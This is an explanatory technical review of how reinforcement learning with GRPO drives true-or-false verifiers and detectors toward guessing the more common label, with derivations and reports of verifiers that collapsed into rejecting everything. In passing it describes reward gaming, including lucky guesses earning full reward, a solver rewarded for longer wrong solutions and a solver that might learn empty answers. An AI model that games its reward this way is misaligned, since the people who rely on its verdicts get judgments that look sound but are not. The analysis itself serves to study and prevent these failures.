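# Guessing from base rates in true-or-false classifiers trained with reinforcement learning, and the rebalancing of training examples

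## Background: how reinforcement learning trains a model to answer true or false

Many language models now work as classifiers. They read a case, usually write out some reasoning, and end with a verdict, which is one of two answers such as True or False. Developers increasingly train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes responses like the well-rewarded ones more probable. This method has a weakness when one answer is much more common than the other in the training data. If the answer is False in nine cases out of ten, a model that always answers False earns nine tenths of the reward without using anything in the cases. A common remedy is rebalancing, which means changing the set of training examples so that both answers appear equally often.

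### What the classifiers judge

Much of the work concerns mathematics. A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution, its own or another model's, is correct. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, treated this as a true/false question. They gave the model a problem and a solution, told it to think step by step, and required it to end with a line containing 1 if the solution's final answer was correct and 0 if it was incorrect. Training raised the verifier's accuracy on competition problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. When Shi and Jin also used the verifier to choose among a weaker model's many attempts at each problem, that model's score on a 2025 competition rose from 54.2% to 70.0%.

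Other judges assess one part of a solution at a time. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a problem, the reasoning so far and one new chunk of reasoning, and then judge only the new chunk. A solver can discard a rejected chunk and write another before continuing.

Detectors are trained in the same way to answer a different question. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a model to detect hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up or that contradict its source text. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained a small model to find security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a guard model to check an AI agent's actions, such as modifying a file or sending a message, before the agent carries them out.

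"Positive" means different things in these fields. A positive example for a verifier is a correct solution, labeled True, while for a detector it is usually a case that contains the fault.

### One training step

One training example might contain a problem, a proposed solution with a sign error in its third line, and the label False. A program assigned the label by comparing the solution's final answer with the answer key. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning and verdict. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

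A widely used way of turning these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation, a rollout with reward r gets the score

$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

This number is the advantage, and it sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages the rollout. Suppose the correct answer is False, and six of eight rollouts say False while two say True. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation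 increases the advantages when the answers in a group hardly vary, because the standard deviation is then small.

When all eight rollouts in a group give the same verdict, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on imperfect verifiers, notes that such groups are common and contribute no gradient, meaning they give no direction in which to adjust the model. They are even more common when the model can give only two verdicts. Xiong and colleagues sampled four rollouts per case and found that their model soon gave the same verdict all four times, and progress stalled after about 200 training steps.

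The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative advantage, within a limit on how far one update can change the model. Each rollout is compared only with others on the same case, which all have the same label, so a case can only push the model toward its own label. A training set with nine False cases for each True one therefore pushes the model toward False much more often than toward True.

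Shi and Jin instead used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which typically trains a second network to estimate the expected reward rather than comparing rollouts within a group. They also used rewards of +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. Under GRPO, this change in rewards would make no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

### A lucky guess earns full reward

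The reward depends only on the verdict. A rollout that finds the sign error and answers False gets 1, and so does one that misreads the problem, objects to a correct line, and answers False. GRPO then gives the whole rollout one advantage, so the bad reasoning becomes more probable along with the right answer. *RSafe* (2025), which trains a safety guard model, states that the ground-truth label supplies the reward and that nothing supervises the reasoning. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes the same consequence in checking written proofs, where responses of very different quality receive an identical signal.

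Li and colleagues measured how common this kind of luck is. In 400 responses from Qwen3-4B, the small model they started from, 138 correctly called the code vulnerable, but 88.4% of those named the wrong type of vulnerability. Of the 16 that named the right type, more than half gave an explanation unrelated to the real flaw. These figures slightly overstate the luck, since 6.6% of the responses that named the wrong type did identify the real cause. Still, a reward based only on the verdict would have given all 138 full credit. Poor reasoning also seems to reduce accuracy, since Huang, Wen and colleagues found in *RLSeek* that hallucination detectors' wrong verdicts are strongly associated with reasoning that lacks explicit grounding in the source text.

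Some designers therefore reward more than the verdict. The vulnerability detector in *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) earns 0.6 for the right verdict, 0.2 for the evidence it cites and 0.2 for the type of flaw. Zheng and colleagues split the reward evenly between the safety verdict and the category of risk. For proof verification, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a second model to grade each rollout at 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, with 0 for a wrong verdict. These schemes reward a guess less than a good analysis, but a right verdict with nothing to support it still earns half the full reward or slightly more.

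### The 90/10 example

The label prior, or base rate, is the share of True and False labels in a set of cases. Suppose 90% of the labels are False, and a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always answers False earns 0.90 on average. A model that reads each case and answers correctly 80% of the time, on True and False cases alike, earns 0.80.

Average reward here equals accuracy, which doesn't show how the two models differ. The difference appears in per-class recall, which is the share of True cases that the model judges True and, separately, the share of False cases that it judges False. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two recalls. A model that always gives the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50%, because its recall is 100% for one class and 0% for the other.

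| Model | Recall on True | Recall on False | Balanced accuracy | Reward at 90% False | Reward at 50% False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers False | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Right 80% of the time on each label | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column shows the simplest argument for rebalancing. When both labels are equally common, always giving the same verdict earns no more than 0.50, and the model that reads the cases earns much more. With the 90/10 mix, that model would need to be right more than 90% of the time on each label to earn more than it would by always giving the more common verdict. A model early in training is rarely that accurate, and it can collapse, which means it gives the same verdict for nearly every case.

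Machine-learning researchers knew long before language models that supervised classifiers, which learn from fixed labelled examples, lean toward the majority class when the classes are very unequal. Reinforcement learning did not automatically prevent this. *BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) describes early work that recast classification as a decision process, and a 2005 theoretical result that tied expected reward directly to classification accuracy, which a model can inflate by always giving the majority answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (Lin, Chen and Qi, 2019) changed the reward and gave larger rewards for cases from the minority class. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) set the size of both the reward and the penalty for a mistake in inverse proportion to the number of examples in the class. In the 90/10 example,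 each True case would then count nine times as much as a False one, so the gains and losses from always answering False would cancel out.

### Where the imbalance comes from

A mix as lopsided as 90/10 is usually unintended, and often arises because the labels depend on how good another model is. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier side by side, and the verifier judges the solver's attempts. At the start the solver was mostly wrong, so most of the labels were False, and under plain GRPO the verifier quickly began rejecting every attempt.

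Judges of single steps tend to have the opposite problem, since even a failed solution can contain many sound steps. The labelling rule can further raise the share of steps labelled correct. In one version of their method, Xiong and colleagues let the solver continue 16 times from each step and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer, so a flawed step passed if even one continuation recovered from it. For their smaller model, 70.2% of the steps were labelled correct, so a judge that approved every step would get an average reward of about 0.70.

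Filtering also shifts the mix of correct and incorrect solutions, sometimes as a side effect of solving another problem. *V1* (2026) also trains solving and verifying together, and its verifier scores solutions in pairs. If both solutions in a pair could be wrong, the solver might learn to produce empty answers, which the verifier could easily mark as wrong for a high reward. To prevent this, *V1* trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. As a result, at least half of the solutions the verifier trains on are correct, and more than half are if any pair contains two correct solutions.

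Filtering training examples by difficulty can unbalance the labels. Developers often drop examples that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because they yield no gradient. But a model that favors one answer tends to find examples with that label easier, so the filter can remove far more of one class than the other. Li and colleagues guarded against this by keeping or dropping each vulnerable piece of code together with its patched version.

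A training set with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions can still be unbalanced on individual problems. Shi and Jin sampled 16 solutions to each problem and found that some easy problems had only correct solutions and some hard ones had only wrong solutions. A verifier trained on these problems can learn to guess from how hard a problem looks instead of checking the solution. Shi and Jin removed both groups, and a verifier trained without this filter fell further behind the one trained with it as training went on.

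Sometimes the fault is rare in practice. Zheng and colleagues say they generated their own training data because agents seldom do something unsafe in real use and writing examples by hand is expensive. Their generated data is still unbalanced, with one unsafe trajectory and three safe ones in each group of trajectories (records of an agent's successive actions).

### Using a base rate and hiding behind one

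It can still be right to take base rates into account. If the earlier model, which is right 80% of the time on each label, judges 1,000 cases of which 900 are False, it will label 80 of the 100 True cases True, but also 180 of the 900 False ones. Only 80 of its 260 True verdicts, about 31%, will be right. If the cases can't be judged any more accurately than this, False is more likely to be correct even when the evidence points to True, and a model that always answers False is reasoning correctly about weak evidence. A doctor who doubts a positive test for a very rare disease is reasoning in much the same way.

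That defence holds only if the evidence remains weak after a proper look at the case and the mix of labels in use matches the one the model learned from. A model takes the label-prior shortcut when it chooses the verdict from the base rate even though the content of the case could have decided it. In the solution with the sign error, for example, the error is enough to show that the solution is wrong, whatever share of solutions is wrong overall. A model that answers False from habit gets this case right, but it would still answer False if someone corrected the sign.

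The failure of the second condition is harder to notice. A verifier that trains alongside its solver, as in *RL Tango*, judges mostly wrong solutions at first and more correct ones as the solver improves. Answering False by default is therefore usually right early in training but becomes less accurate later.

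## Theory: why an unequal label mix rewards one constant answer

### When evidence outweighs the base rate

A model that has read a case has some evidence about it, such as a line of algebra that looks wrong. Call that evidence e, and let π be the share of True labels in the training set. Out of all the cases, a fraction π × P(e | True) are True cases that show this evidence, and a fraction (1 − π) × P(e | False) are False cases that show it. The better verdict is the label of the larger group, so the model should answer True exactly when

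$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{True})}{P(e \mid \text{False})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is in True cases as in False ones. The right side is the prior odds against True. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no other rule using the same evidence has a higher expected reward.

Suppose 80% of the labels are False, so the odds against True are 4 to 1. The model gets a signal that is right 70% of the time on each label. When the signal points to True, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. That is less than 4, so False is still the better answer. Always answering False earns 0.80, while following the signal earns 0.70. With equal numbers of True and False labels, the odds are 1 to 1, and any signal better than a coin toss is worth following.

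Evidence is rarely this uniform. A model can easily find some errors if it looks for them but can't find others. Suppose a verifier can determine the correct label with certainty in one case in five, regardless of the label, and has no useful evidence about the rest. On a set with 80% False labels, its best policy is to give the correct verdict where it can and answer False everywhere else, which earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. Answering False without reading anything earns 0.80. The two figures are 0.92 and 0.90 on a 90/10 set, and 0.60 and 0.50 on a balanced set. Reading the cases adds 0.2 times the share of the rarer label, so the gain is five times as large on the balanced set as on the 90/10 set.

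### How the expected reward favors rejection

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, worked out what this means for a verifier in training. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge solutions, with a reward of 0.7 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Let P1 be the verifier's recall on correct solutions and P2 its recall on wrong ones. Its expected reward is

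$$E[R] = 0.7\,\big(\pi P_1 + (1-\pi) P_2\big)$$

Suppose only 10% of the solutions are correct. If the verifier that can settle one case in five tosses a coin on the other four, its recall is 0.6 on both correct solutions (P1) and wrong ones (P2), and its expected reward is 0.42. If it instead answers False whenever it is unsure, P1 falls to 0.2, P2 rises to 1.0, and the expected reward rises to 0.644. Balanced accuracy stays at 60%, because the verifier is no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

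To get a general result, Yang and colleagues assumed that P1 + P2 stays constant over a few adjacent training steps, so that a gain in one recall costs an equal loss in the other. Writing S for that sum gives

$$E[R] = 0.7\,\big((2\pi - 1)P_1 + (1-\pi)S\big)$$

When fewer than half the solutions are correct, 2π − 1 is negative and the reward rises as P1 falls. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-7B, roughly 10% of solutions were correct early in training and roughly 45% late. Cutting P1 from 0.6 to 0.2 would therefore raise the reward by 0.224 early but only 0.028 late. The incentive to reject shrank to an eighth of its size as the solver improved, but it never reversed. The same appendix derives reward weights that would cancel this incentive.

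The assumption that P1 + P2 is constant holds exactly in the example, where only coin tosses change, but it is a simplification in general. If a verifier starts rejecting cases in which the evidence has likelihood ratio L, it loses L units of P1 for each unit of P2 it gains. This raises the reward as long as L is below the prior odds, which is the likelihood-ratio rule again. The sum stays constant only when L = 1, meaning the evidence favors neither label.

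The assumption must also fail once P2 reaches 1.0. If the example verifier then began rejecting solutions it can tell are correct, its expected reward would fall from 0.644 to 0.63. The expected reward therefore favors answering False when in doubt but slightly disfavors complete collapse into always answering False. That margin of 0.014 is small enough to be lost in training, and finding out whether it is lost requires looking at the updates themselves.

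### What one GRPO update does to a verdict

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, a method that trains one model as both solver and verifier without an answer key, derived the GRPO gradient for a bare verdict. Let p be the probability that the model answers True on a case labelled True. With a large group of rollouts, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)). A True verdict then has the advantage √((1 − p)/p), and a False verdict has −√(p/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the expected gradient

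$$\sigma\,\big(\nabla \log p - \nabla \log (1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The quantity on the right, log(p/(1 − p)), is the log-odds of the verdict. It is 0 when p is one half, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about −3.9 when p is 0.02. GRPO pushes the log-odds toward the case's label with strength σ, which is greatest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, whether the more likely verdict is right or wrong.

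Pan and colleagues derived a different expression, 2σ∇log p, because they treated the gradients of log p and log(1 − p) as opposites. Their earlier equation shows that the two differ in size by a factor of p/(1 − p), so they are exact opposites only at p = 1/2. At p = 0.9, the expression gives a fifth of the correct value.

Two other derivations support σ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a version of the result for groups of any size. If k of G rollouts are right, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradients of the right and the wrong rollouts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the function of p that each algorithm maximizes. For GRPO, this function is close to 2 arcsin √p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is again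 σ.

Pan and colleagues conclude from their gradient that training a verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions is equivalent to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. Adding the gradients from a correct and a wrong solution does give a similar contrast, provided the verifier is about equally good on both, so that the two values of σ match. But the methods are not equivalent, because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, while here each prompt contains a different solution. The resemblance is still useful, because anything that makes the verifier answer True equally often on both solutions tends to cancel out.

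They also conclude that GRPO creates its own curriculum. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. The push is about 0.22 on the correct solutions and 0.5 on the wrong ones, so training concentrates on the wrong solutions, which the verifier judges worse. This conclusion still holds after their algebra is corrected. But the push doesn't always increase with the error rate, because σ measures how uncertain the verifier is, not how often it is wrong. If the verifier accepts 95% of wrong solutions, the push on them also falls to about 0.22, even though its judgments of them now need much more correction.

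### The net push on a model that ignores the case

Now consider a model that has stopped using the content of the cases and answers True with the same probability q on all of them. Each True case pushes its log-odds up by √(q(1 − q)), and each False case pushes them down by the same amount. A share π of the cases are True, so the average push is

$$(2\pi - 1)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

When q = 0.5, the push is −0.4 with 10% True labels and −0.05 with 45%. Its sign is the same for every q between 0 and 1, so the model drifts toward the more common answer until it gives only that answer. When half the labels are True (π = 1/2), the push is zero for every q, which is the theoretical reason for balancing the labels.

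Ordinary supervised training raises the log-probability of the right label. Its average push on the same model is π − q, which reaches zero when q equals π. On a set with 10% True labels, a supervised model that learned nothing from the cases would settle at answering True 10% of the time, while a GRPO model would continue toward never answering True. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any function over plain p, and pointed out that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them. A model that ignores its input lacks that flexibility, so maximizing log p takes it to the base rate, while maximizing p or 2 arcsin √p takes it to a constant answer.

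Balanced labels remove the push toward a constant answer, but they can correct an existing lean only if the model has some ability to tell True cases from False ones. Without that ability, a q that has already fallen to 0.02 stays there on average under balanced labels. Suppose the model answers True on 30% of True cases and 5% of False ones, and every case affects the same general tendency to answer True. On average, each True case pushes that tendency up by about 0.46, and each False case pushes it down by about 0.22. The net push per case is +0.12 on a balanced set, which corrects the lean toward False, but −0.15 with 10% True labels, which makes the lean worse. The automatic curriculum that Pan and colleagues described can therefore restore a biased verifier, but only if the verifier can still distinguish the cases a little and the label mix isn't too unequal.

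A penalty of ordinary strength for moving away from the starting model may slow the drift in q, but it won't stop it. Many developers use a KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved, multiplied by a coefficient β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) sets out the known solution to this penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For a model that ignores the case, True earns π on average and False earns 1 − π, so the penalized optimum shifts the log-odds by (2π − 1)/β. With 10% True labels and β = 0.1, the shift is −8, enough to take q from 50% to about 0.03%. Yang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further relative to the reward.

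### Why collapse is hard to leave

The formulas with σ describe very large groups. With G rollouts, a group is unanimous, and so gives no gradient, with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

At q = 0.02 and 8 rollouts, this happens about 85% of the time. The table shows how strongly a single True case pushes the model toward True as the model becomes less likely to answer True. The GRPO column for 8 rollouts uses Bay and Yearick's exact sum over the possible groups. Plain policy gradient, the older method, rewards right answers without dividing by the standard deviation. A learning rate can rescale any of these methods, so the useful comparison is down each column.

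| Probability of answering True | Supervised training | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, 8 rollouts | Plain policy gradient | Unanimous groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 85% |

Supervised training pushes hardest on the cases that the model gets confidently wrong. Both forms of reinforcement learning push only weakly on these cases, because they learn only from the verdicts the model produces, and it rarely produces the correct one. With 8 rollouts, a True case has about a ninth of the effect when the model answers True with probability q = 0.02 that it has at q = 0.5. As a result, q changes quickly in the middle of its range and gets stuck near the end.

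In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics problems with groups of four, and 69% of 800 logged groups were unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong. If every problem had matched the model's average success rate of about 25%, the figure would have been 32%. They proved that variation between problems can only raise the unanimity rate, because the rate is a convex function of the success probability. A collapsed verifier is close to the extreme case of such variation. It is almost always right on one label and almost always wrong on the other, so its average success rate on a balanced set is 50%. At q = 0.02, 85% of its groups of eight are unanimous, compared with fewer than 1% if every example had a 50% success rate. Someone watching only the average reward would see 0.5 and could easily mistake the collapsed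 verifier for one that is still guessing at random.

Larger groups help. When Nie and colleagues increased the group size from four rollouts to eight, a GRPO variant's test accuracy rose from 28.4% to 81.7%, compared with 25.5% before training. Eight rollouts are too few when one verdict has a probability of only 0.02, because 72% of groups would still be unanimous with 16 rollouts and 27% with 64.

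They also tried scoring each rollout +1 or −1 regardless of the rest of its group, so that unanimous groups count too. Accuracy reached 73.8% with four rollouts and 85.8% with eight. A collapsed verifier probably wouldn't gain as much. When a model answers False 98% of the time (q = 0.02), discouraging one more False hardly changes the odds, and the total push toward True from a True case is about 0.04, compared with 0.05 under GRPO. False cases still push equally hard toward False, so the label mix matters as much as before. Even in mathematics, the gain was not consistent. On a harder benchmark with groups of eight, the fixed scores averaged 29.3% and the GRPO variant 32.3%.

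Another common remedy, used by the algorithm DAPO, is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until there are enough mixed ones. For a model that ignores the case, groups with either label are mixed equally often, so discarding the unanimous ones leaves the label mix unchanged. But it raises the average push per group. At q = 0.02 with 8 rollouts, the push goes from 0.05 to 0.34, though nearly seven groups have to be sampled for each one kept. On a balanced set, this speeds up any real learning. On a 90/10 set, it also speeds up the last stage of collapse, which the unanimous groups had slowed. It therefore makes sense to balance the classes when filtering this way. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did both when training a text classifier, filtering out zero-advantage examples and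 balancing the classes within each batch.

### Shared parameters, reasoning text and clipping

The net-push formula assumes that every case moves one shared tendency. If each case instead had its own parameter, every True case would move toward True without interference from the others, and the label mix wouldn't matter. Bay and Yearick tested their theory on 6,000 simulated prompts that shared no parameters. Their formula predicted the fraction of unanimous groups almost perfectly, and GRPO brought the hardest quarter of the prompts to a 99% success rate. This confirms the arithmetic for single prompts, but the simulation could not have shown a collapse because its prompts didn't affect one another. A language model lies somewhere between these two extremes, and none of these derivations gives a way to calculate where. Presumably the cases that the model can barely distinguish share the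 most, so collapse should be most likely among them.

The derivations also treat the verdict as a single choice, whereas most verifiers write out reasoning first. That gives some ground for optimism. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) contains a theorem about this. Let α be the chance that a rollout with correct reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for a rollout with incorrect reasoning, and c the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of a correctly reasoned rollout is

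$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often. GRPO can therefore favor good reasoning without ever checking it.

In open-ended mathematics, β, the chance that bad reasoning still reaches the right answer, is small. With two possible verdicts, it depends on the model's default answer. Suppose a fifth of the rollouts reason correctly and always reach the right verdict, while the rest answer False 90% of the time. On a True case, β is 0.1 and a correctly reasoned rollout has an average advantage of about 1.60. On a False case, β is 0.9 and the advantage is only about 0.29, because the default answer is usually right too. The average advantage of reasoning correctly is about 0.43 on a set that is 90% False and about 0.95 on a balanced set. An unequal mix therefore weakens the reward for correct reasoning as well as pushing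 the verdict toward one side.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split a model's success in a similar way, into the probability of reasoning to the answer and the probability of reaching it otherwise:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

When a model guesses between two verdicts as if tossing a fair coin, the guessing term p_g is one half. If it reasons its way to the answer a fifth of the time and guesses the rest of the time, it is right 60% of the time, and only a third of its correct answers come from reasoning. GRPO gives the lucky guesses the same advantage as the reasoned answers. Wang and colleagues proposed giving every correct rollout a fixed advantage, however rare correct rollouts are in its group. A small model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics tests, half of which have a limited set of possible answers, compared with 34.2% under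 GRPO. DAPO, which doesn't target guessing, reached 36.3%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much harm the guesses do.

A binary reward also doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad among rollouts that reach the right verdict. Dymetman showed that such a reward has infinitely many optimal policies, since any policy that is always right scores 1. As the KL penalty becomes very small, the ideal solution is the starting model restricted to its right answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Li and colleagues' vulnerability detector, for example, started out naming the wrong type of flaw in most of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The ideal solution would make the verdicts more accurate but leave that proportion the same. Dymetman argued that a model unable to represent the ideal solution tends to concentrate on a few kinds of high-scoring output instead, and illustrated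 this with a toy experiment. According to a theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a correct response's expected share of the update is proportional to its current probability, and a response much rarer than 1 in the group size usually goes unsampled and loses probability to the others. If careful analyses are rare and confident guesses common, the guesses receive most of the reinforcement on cases where both are right.

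The derivations describe a first update, made while the model is still the one that produced the rollouts. In practice, GRPO often makes several updates from one batch and clips them, ignoring further gains once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A True verdict with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before the clip takes effect, but one at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. Pan and colleagues raised their limit to 28% to keep outputs from becoming repetitive, which would let the second verdict rise to 0.0256. *ReSPO* (2026) identifies a related problem when a model keeps learning from older rollouts. GRPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, so a rewarded True verdict that has since become a hundred times less likely gets a hundredth of the weight. The signal that could make the verdict more common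 again is therefore weakest when the model has almost stopped giving it.

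## Training reports: verifiers that came to reject everything

By the arithmetic above, a verifier that trains mostly on wrong solutions should drift toward rejecting every solution. Several research groups have observed this, though most mention it only briefly, to explain why they adopted a remedy.

### A verifier trained beside its solver

In *RL Tango*, the solver is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics but can read longer inputs. The solver writes its solution in marked steps. The verifier judges each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training alternates between three updates of the solver and one of the verifier. The verifier receives a reward when its final verdict matches the answer key, with a bonus for following the required format. Its judgments of individual steps are neither rewarded nor penalized.

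Because most of the solutions were wrong at first, the verifier "quickly collapses" to calling every solution incorrect. The team called this state "trivial but locally stable", which fits the theory. They sampled five rollouts per prompt, so a verifier that still answered True 2% of the time would get no gradient from about 90% of prompts.

The collapse also harms the solver, because part of the solver's reward comes from the verifier's step judgments. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier calls it correct and −1/K if incorrect. The algorithm normalizes these rewards across the solutions to the same problem. Each token's step advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after that token.

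If a collapsed verifier marks every step incorrect and all the solutions have the same number of steps, the step rewards are all equal and the verifier contributes nothing. If the lengths differ, the effect is worse, because the rewards favor longer solutions. Take two wrong solutions, one with 4 steps and one with 10. Each step earns −0.25 in the short solution and −0.10 in the long one. After normalization, the step advantage at the first token is about −6.3 for the short solution and +6.3 for the long one. Step advantages start with a weight of 0.1, which reduces these to about ±0.63. Both solutions are wrong, so they score the same against the answer key, and the solver learns only to write more steps. The team had divided by K, the number of steps, to avoid this kind of preference. They didn't report whether solutions grew longer, only that the collapsed verifier gave poor step signals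 and degraded the joint training.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used Qwen2.5-1.5B as both solver and verifier on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words. With the verifier frozen, the solver's accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 training steps and finished below the baseline, which was apparently ordinary GRPO with no verifier. The frozen verifier was inaccurate but had not collapsed, so the result shows that bad judgments of reasoning steps can hold a solver back, but not how much damage a collapsed verifier does.

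The paper describes the collapse in about two sentences, without giving the share of wrong solutions, a training curve or the number of steps. The solver averaged 25.8% on five competition benchmarks before reinforcement learning, but the training problems may have been easier than those benchmarks. The paper also reports no full run without the remedy, which gave more weight to verdicts on correct solutions. It therefore doesn't show whether the verifier collapsed with 70% wrong solutions or only with 95%.

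### Three wrong solutions for every correct one

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, did report the label mix. They collected a solver's attempts from its own reinforcement learning. A small model was given each attempt with a reference solution and wrote a critique ending in True or False. The base model could hardly write a critique in the required form, so the team first fine-tuned the verifier on the critiques with the right verdict. They then started reinforcement learning, rewarding only the verdict.

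In the run that failed, about 75% of the examples were wrong solutions. This may be partly because the team had cleaned the data by removing attempts that a program for comparing mathematical answers marked as identical. Correct attempts at a problem all reach the same answer, while wrong ones can reach many, so this step probably removed correct attempts more often.

In an appendix, the team reported that the verifier quickly shifted its predictions toward False for every case, and that sampling correct and wrong solutions 1:1 solved the problem. A figure plots the training statistics of the unbalanced run, but the text beside it doesn't give the model's size, the number of runs or the recall on each label, so it's unclear how complete the collapse was or whether it would happen again. Another figure shows that the balanced 7B verifier's reward and F1 score (a combination of precision and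 recall) rose gradually.

For the main verifier, the team kept only cases with an accuracy rate below 60%, to draw attention to correct solutions that are in the minority. If the balanced run in the appendix used this filter too, its training set differed in difficulty as well as label mix, and either change could have stopped the drift toward rejecting everything. The label mix is still the more likely explanation, because dropping easy problems would normally leave an even larger share of wrong solutions, which should make the drift worse.

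Yang, Guo and colleagues didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation and used no KL penalty. *RL Tango* did divide by the standard deviation and used a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. The verifier collapsed in both cases, so the collapse doesn't seem to depend on either setting.

A collapse like this could be hard to notice in the finished system. Yang, Guo and colleagues used their verifier to weight votes among 16 solutions to each problem. Each vote's weight was 0.15 plus the share of 16 critiques that judged the solution correct. If the verifier rejected everything, every vote would have a weight of 0.15 and the result would be an ordinary majority vote. For the 1.5B solver, majority voting scored 55.7%, compared with 58.2% with the balanced verifier, so total collapse would have lowered the score by only 2.5 points.

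The team also let the system decline to answer when the verifier's score was low, and scored each problem +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A system whose verifier rejected everything would decline every question and score 0, slightly better than the −1.6 (on a scale from −100 to 100) that the same solver got by answering every question once.

### Training on buggy programs alone

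In the best-documented case, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained models to judge short Python functions as CORRECT (True here) or BUGGY (False). A BUGGY verdict had to include a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. Answering CORRECT earned a fixed reward, whether or not the function was correct. Answering BUGGY earned a larger reward if the counterexample worked and nothing otherwise. If the reward had instead been for matching the label, a model could have earned it just by answering BUGGY.

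In one run, the training set contained only buggy programs. Before training, the model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, classified 80% of held-out correct programs as correct. By step 30, it classified none of them as correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model with the same rewards on a set in which half the programs were correct. At step 10, the model trained only on buggy programs recognized 92% of held-out buggy programs, compared with 26% for the model trained on both kinds. The mixed set had pushed its model toward CORRECT at first, because that verdict earned a reward without any check. The label mix therefore changed the direction of the drift, but the mixed run did not produce a reliable verifier either.

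The size of the reward also mattered. In these two runs, the average reward for attempting a counterexample on a buggy program was 1.25 times the reward for answering CORRECT. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised this ratio to 2 on the mixed set, the model still called 79% of correct programs correct after 100 steps. At a ratio of 3, the figure fell to 13% by step 40 and had recovered only to 45% by step 100. Equal numbers of each label therefore don't prevent a bias toward rejection if the reward for rejecting is high enough relative to the reward for accepting.

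The run on buggy programs had no correct programs in its training set, so the model was never rewarded for rejecting one. Its habit of rejecting correct programs must have spread from the buggy ones through shared parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov compared gradients to measure this coupling between classes. On a logic task, an update from one class moved the verdict on the other class 1.03 times as much as on its own, as if both classes shared a single bias. The coupling on code was nearly as strong. These results are close to the net-push formula's assumption that every case moves one common tendency. But these models give their verdict before anything else, and the coupling may be weaker in a verifier that reasons first.

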